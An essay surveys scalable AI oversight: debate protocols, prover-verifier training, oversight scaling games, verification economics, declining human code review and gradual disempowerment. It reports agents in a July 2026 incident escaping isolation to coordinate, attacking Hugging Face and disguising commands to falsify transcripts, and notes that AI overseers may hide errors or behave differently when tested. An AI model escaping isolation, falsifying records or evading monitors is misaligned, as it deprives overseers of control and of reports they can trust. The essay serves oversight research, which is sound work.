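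Paul Christiano proposed training AI models in repeated rounds. In each round, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, each of which handles one part of a question. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the person uses copies of that model in the next round. The gains would compound because each improved model helps to produce the next. If every question splits into ten parts, six rounds could in theory produce a model that does the equivalent of a million small tasks.

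The method assumes that the person can divide any question into parts that make sense separately, and can combine the answers without adding errors. If an answer depends on 100 parts and each is right 99% of the time, all 100 will be right only about 37% of the time, unless someone catches the mistakes. Some questions, like those about the interacting variables in Halford's experiment, may not divide well.

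### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a weakness, called the obfuscated-arguments problem, in debates that break a claim into parts. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that an honest opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. The problem arose in experiments without anyone designing it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on prime numbers. Let x be a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test tells Bob that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. He has to pick a range to challenge, and Alice then divides that range into ten. He would need to guess correctly about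 300 times in a row. A judge who let Bob present the quick test would not be fooled, but many complicated arguments have no such test.

An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge. This loses much of the benefit of debate, because an argument about a large program would need full documentation of every part.

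Prover-estimator debate instead lets Bob admit he is unsure. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that part. A person judges the final small claim. If one part in ten is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice can't tell where he is badly wrong, so she gains little by challenging him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can on average avoid being beaten by her when she is dishonest, if each step has only a few parts.

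The protocol also requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the majority still stands if a few turn out to be flawed. A proof that needs all ten of its lemmas is much more fragile. In the theorem, the reward guaranteed for honesty shrinks with every level of the argument. If small doubts grow up to fourfold at each step and the argument has ten levels, the guarantee is only about one four-millionth of what is at stake in the final round. This could be a very weak signal for training an AI.

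The judge must still be right about the final claim, as in ordinary debate. Experts can also miss mistakes in an argument about how to catch them. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because the definition of stability was wrong, and three of the six authors found and fixed it.

### How debates have worked in practice

Early experiments with human judges had conflicting results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a story they had little time to read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did help people answer questions from the same collection. They attributed the difference partly to longer debates and to letting the judges ask questions, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

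In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped model judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but gave mixed results on other tasks.

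In these experiments, a debater who had read the story could help the judge by quoting the right passage, and the judge could trust that the quotation was genuine. But someone overseeing a more capable AI system may have all the same information as the system and still be unable to follow its reasoning. The human experiments provide little evidence about that situation.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

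Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied a gap in ability rather than information. They first trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and its solutions became harder to follow. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

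They then trained a large model, the prover, together with a verifier whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. They rewarded the prover in some cases for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in others for convincing it with wrong ones. They added these misleading solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the same tricks stopped working. As training continued, people got faster and more accurate at judging the prover's honest solutions, although the method had used no human judgments of clarity.

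This made the prover less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The method also worked poorly when the verifier was much smaller than this one or as large as the prover. That is discouraging for the long run because the gap between people and models widens as models grow, though a series of intermediate models might help.

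Using a separate model as a translator may avoid the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for a weaker checker. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after rewriting, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. But they used small models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people.

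Both methods also depend on problems with known answers. And a solution that is easy to check may not show how the model found the answer, because the translator only has to reach the same answer in steps the checker can follow. Finding out whether a model reasons honestly would require other evidence.

### Oversight as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees increases. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or resist the other, the Houdini. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

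They then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher. They allowed oversight in stages, where the trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They chose the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
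| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly a success. A chess player can expect to score about 9% against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The Guards did little better than that in the last two games, though the scales aren't directly comparable.

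More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, however, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender. The games are much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, the hidden code was often obvious to humans, and no people acted as Guards. The percentages are therefore better evidence that task design matters than of how often people will fail.

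Even a high success rate may not last if people have to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability p of failing, and one failure is permanent, the chance of never having failed falls to half after

log(½) / log(1 − p)

attempts. When p is 10%, this is between six and seven attempts. With a new generation of models every four months, that would be just over two years. When p is 1%, it would be about 23 years. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, whereas the estimates suggest it would rise if models improved faster than their overseers.

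### What people still have to understand

No checker can determine which questions are worth asking or which answers matter. Lean, for example, can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is important.

People also have to notice when a specification leaves something out. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of names alphabetically, but requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. This omission is easy to spot, but gaps in a long specification are harder to see. According to a forum discussion started by bumbledraven (2026), a programmer found two bugs in April 2026 in software that had been proved correct in Lean. One was in behaviour that nobody had specified, and the other was in underlying software that the proof assumed to be correct.

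Many questions have no formal statement, such as whether a medical trial is fair to its patients or whether a line of research is worth ten years of someone's career. Debate could help with these by bringing out facts and objections. But if every judge shares the same prejudice, more debates won't correct it, and two debaters trained to win will both learn to appeal to it.

Theorem statements may also get harder to understand over time. People can check an AI proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without following it because they already know what the theorem says. Suppose instead that an AI system proves a result about objects it has invented, using 50 new definitions that depend on one another. The kernel could still check the proof easily, but nobody would know what the proof established until they learned the definitions.

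## What each answer implies for long-run oversight

If people can't understand everything machines do, they have to choose what to check themselves, what to leave to other machines and what to forbid. The right choice depends partly on whether cognitive tools bring constant-factor or compounding gains.

If better interfaces improve human understanding by only a constant factor, they help for a limited time. When machine capability doubles every four months, a tenfold improvement lets people keep up for 13 more months. That is useful, but oversight that has to last for decades needs something else. People could delegate checking, for example to proof checkers or debates, so that their own workload hardly grows. They could deploy machines only where they can check the results. Or they could slow development, which would keep each tool useful for longer. If capability doubled every eight months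 instead of four, the same tenfold improvement would let people keep up for 27 more months.

If gains compound, they probably do so only in subjects that people can build up from reusable definitions and lemmas. Oversight then depends on getting machine work in that form. A company could reject any AI-written program that isn't divided into named parts with stated purposes, and a mathematics journal could reject any proof whose lemmas others can't reuse.

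Somebody also has to pay for exposition, since machines can now produce proofs much faster than people can explain them. A funder who pays only for theorems will tend to get theorems that nobody understands. Funders could instead hold back part of the money until someone outside the project has used the result to prove something new.

This policy doesn't help with work that can't be compressed. If a trained network has no short description, requiring one will produce either nothing or a misleading summary, and people will again have to delegate, limit or slow. Complying also costs money, so a firm that ignores the requirement can undercut one that follows it.

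### Cheap to do and expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this incentive. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1) and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K is the scale of computing power and accumulated knowledge, w is the wage, and S is the experience of the person checking. t is how long it takes to learn the truth about a piece of work, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can often judge the work sooner, so a larger S lowers the cost.

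A firm automates a task when the machine is cheaper than a worker. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a budget, B, which reflects what the task is worth and what a failure would cost the firm. Some tasks are cheap to automate but cost more than B to check, and competition pushes firms to automate them anyway.

Suppose the wage is 1 and people can afford to check half of all tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard.

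| K | Cheap to automate | Automated and affordable to check | Automated but too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column doubles whenever K does, until no tasks are left to automate. Catalini and colleagues define their "measurability gap" slightly differently, as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. In the first row that gap is minus 25 percentage points, although an eighth of all tasks already run unchecked. They acknowledge that the gap can be negative. The last column is the better measure of risk.

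They expect the problem to get worse because S will fall as machines take over the routine work that trains experts. In the model's simplest version, long-run experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If that time halves, experience eventually halves, and every check costs twice as much. Experts also speed up their own replacement because each of their corrections can become training data.

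The proposed remedies change the terms of the second equation or the budget. Liability laws and compulsory insurance would raise B by making firms pay for their failures. "Flight simulators for work" would raise S, though Catalini and colleagues concede that machines could automate any task that people can simulate perfectly, so practice can take experts up to the frontier but not past it. Better monitoring and tamper-evident records would lower t. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to fund shared libraries of rare failures, because a firm bears the full cost of recording its own failures but gets little of the benefit.

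They propose a limit on deployment as well. If X is the most harm a firm or a regulator will accept, the amount of agent work, L, must satisfy

L ≤ X / ((1 − τ)(1 − s)).

Here s is the share of the work that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. If s rises from 50% to 75%, the firm may deploy twice as many agents, which gives it a reason to invest in checking. But the limit on agents is also ten times higher when τ is 0.99 than when it is 0.9, and nobody can measure τ that precisely, so a firm that wanted to deploy more could make a more optimistic estimate.

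### The assumption that keeps checking expensive

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of automating depends on computing power, but the cost of verifying does not. This assumption keeps verification expensive while everything else gets cheaper. They do consider using AI systems to verify work, at a cost that falls as K grows. But they assume that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI that did the work, so firms save money while undetected errors accumulate.

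How much this matters depends on how far the errors overlap. If an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong and a checker misses one in ten of those mistakes, 1% of all tasks contain an undetected error. If the checker learned from the same data as the system and misses eight in ten, 8% of tasks contain undetected errors, and a second checker of the same kind may catch few of those. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap is large but don't measure it.

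The assumption is plausible for two copies of the same language model but false for the kernel of a proof checker, which follows fixed rules and isn't trained on data. Catalini and colleagues themselves consider mathematical proofs easy to verify. Debate falls in between, because the debaters have opposite incentives but may still overlook the same things.

Suppose instead that better tools halve the effort needed for every check each year. A task that takes 100 times too much effort to check today would become feasible to check in a little under seven years. Because the model has a fixed list of tasks, the unchecked share would eventually shrink to nothing, but only after years of unverified work. Outside the model, machines keep taking on new and harder tasks, so the unchecked share could stay large even as each particular task becomes easier to check.

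Some checks also can't be hurried. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, a faster computer can shorten the wait only by finding a reliable early sign of them.

### A company that doubled its output

Software is a good place to look for these effects because programmers traditionally review one another's changes and the records survive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before they become part of the product.

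Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of the increase was due to AI. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers within the same month, AI use is associated with output about 1.5 times as high.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
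| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The first and third rows together imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed grew about ninefold. By the end, it was roughly equal to the total number of pull requests in early 2025.

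The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with a fixed human capacity for review. Reviewers approved most of the extra work without comment, and the company sent the rest to machines.

The share of code changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and barely capture how hard the code will be to maintain. The AI reviewers may have reviewed the code well, or the problems may take longer to appear. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no cap on spending, so other firms may have changed less.

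Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI were reviewed by someone other than the author, and that share held steady. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The drop was much clearer among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise finds that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

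Code reviewers are also using AI to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The first use could improve comprehension, but the second makes oversight depend partly on the AI's judgment, since a person may never see the changes it ranks last.

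### Why overseers get worse at overseeing

Catalini and colleagues worry about young people who never become experts. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that existing experts decline too, because supervising an AI agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

In the process they describe, an agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can assess them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users get tired of approving and stop looking closely. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Since they no longer do the work themselves, they get less practice at noticing when something is wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation, in which operators become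 less prepared to take over in an emergency as the machine does more of the work.

Careless approvals may also make later systems worse. Developers train models on human feedback, so if tired users approve bad actions, the next model may learn to repeat them.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiments, and much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from users' accounts of their own experience. Their argument still fits what happened at He's company, where silent approvals grew but written comments didn't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make users stop and think at important moments, training to recognise fatigue, job rotation and regular practice. These measures would help people use a fixed capacity better, but they would also slow the work down, which firms competing on speed will resist.

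Another approach is to ration attention. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false alarms. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day were real and the teams could handle about 1,480, so a perfect filter would have let them deal with every real alert.

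Conklin and colleagues' own proposal is for submarines, where the same sailor may have to watch for cyberattacks while the crew is avoiding a collision. Software would estimate how busy the operator is from the vessel's depth, nearby contacts and manoeuvres. It would then handle an alert itself, show the operator only the riskiest step, request a full review, or pass the alert to experts on shore. Nobody has tested this. Conklin and colleagues recognise that operators could learn to approve whatever a good filter shows them, so they propose keeping every hidden alert for later audit and having people review a sample.

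### Seventy thousand messages

Investigators faced the same problem on a larger scale after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

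One person would need 1,167 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read all of the roughly 70,000 items at one minute each. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. If they had done nothing but read for eight hours a day, they would have read about one item in eight. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

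The investigators coped by handing much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents", using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. AI classifiers sorted the messages by topic. For some questions, the team used random samples. For example, one agent had been assigning work to many others, and 9 of 30 sampled agents had received tasks from it directly or indirectly. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate (about 15% to 50% of agents), but the amount of reading doesn't grow with the number of messages. The investigators also questioned OpenAI's staff and went back twice for more data and experiments.

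Even if the evaluators had read everything, they might still not have understood it. They first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were also false in places, because agents had found a way to make one command look like another.

One of the investigators says, in a post reproduced by The Code, that they worked out the overall story and got a fairly good general picture of how the agents reasoned about important topics. The investigator adds that they had no strong reason to think the AI systems helping them would sabotage the investigation, and that overseeing AI looks set to get harder. This was a partial success for delegated checking, under fairly favourable conditions. Finding out what in the agents' training caused such behaviour would take longer, and METR acknowledges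 in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Slow down, rely on AI overseers, or steer only the goals

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could show whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace.

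The usual objection to slowing automation is that rivals won't stop. Catalini and colleagues call the goal futile and compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If one country paused for a year while its rival's systems kept doubling every four months, the rival would gain a factor of eight. This is a strong argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that both sides can check. Catalini and colleagues' own plan, in which democracies close their markets to uncertified AI services, would take considerable coordination too. A slower pace helps oversight only if people use the time to get better at it.

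Relying on AI overseers needs no such agreement, and it is already happening. Supporters can point out that human review was never perfect and that machines don't get tired. The objection is that the overseers may share the mistakes of the systems they watch, or help hide them. Investigators who can't trust their AI assistants would also have to check the assistants' work. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, which makes oversight more difficult for both humans and AIs.

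People could test an AI overseer by planting known errors and counting how many it catches. This would measure its error rate without requiring them to understand every case. But the rate would apply only to errors like the ones they thought to plant, and an overseer that could recognise tests might behave differently outside them.

A third view is that people need to control only the goals, much as managers direct engineers whose code they couldn't follow. On this view, falling behind machine reasoning is no worse than being unable to follow an expert's reasoning, which most people already accept.

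But those managers can turn to other people who do understand, including rival experts who can expose a mistake. Choosing goals is also hard without understanding the options. Someone who asks for a cheaper electricity system may not know that the proposed plan saves money by allowing a blackout every 20 years. They can reject that trade-off only if somebody, or some system they have reason to trust, points it out.

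Jan Kulveit and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Over a few decades, people could lose control even if each replacement is sensible by itself and every AI system does what its owner asks. This could happen without a rebellion or any single failure that an overseer could have caught.

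The mechanism is plausible. Many states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes give their citizens little say, which is a rough parallel. No one knows how fast it would work. People would start with legal ownership and the vote, and could use both to keep institutions answerable to them if they acted before those powers became formalities. AI systems might help them see what was changing.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, counting failures is a poor way to detect the problem. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of changes that developers reversed stayed flat while the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so tracking only failures would have missed the decline in human review.
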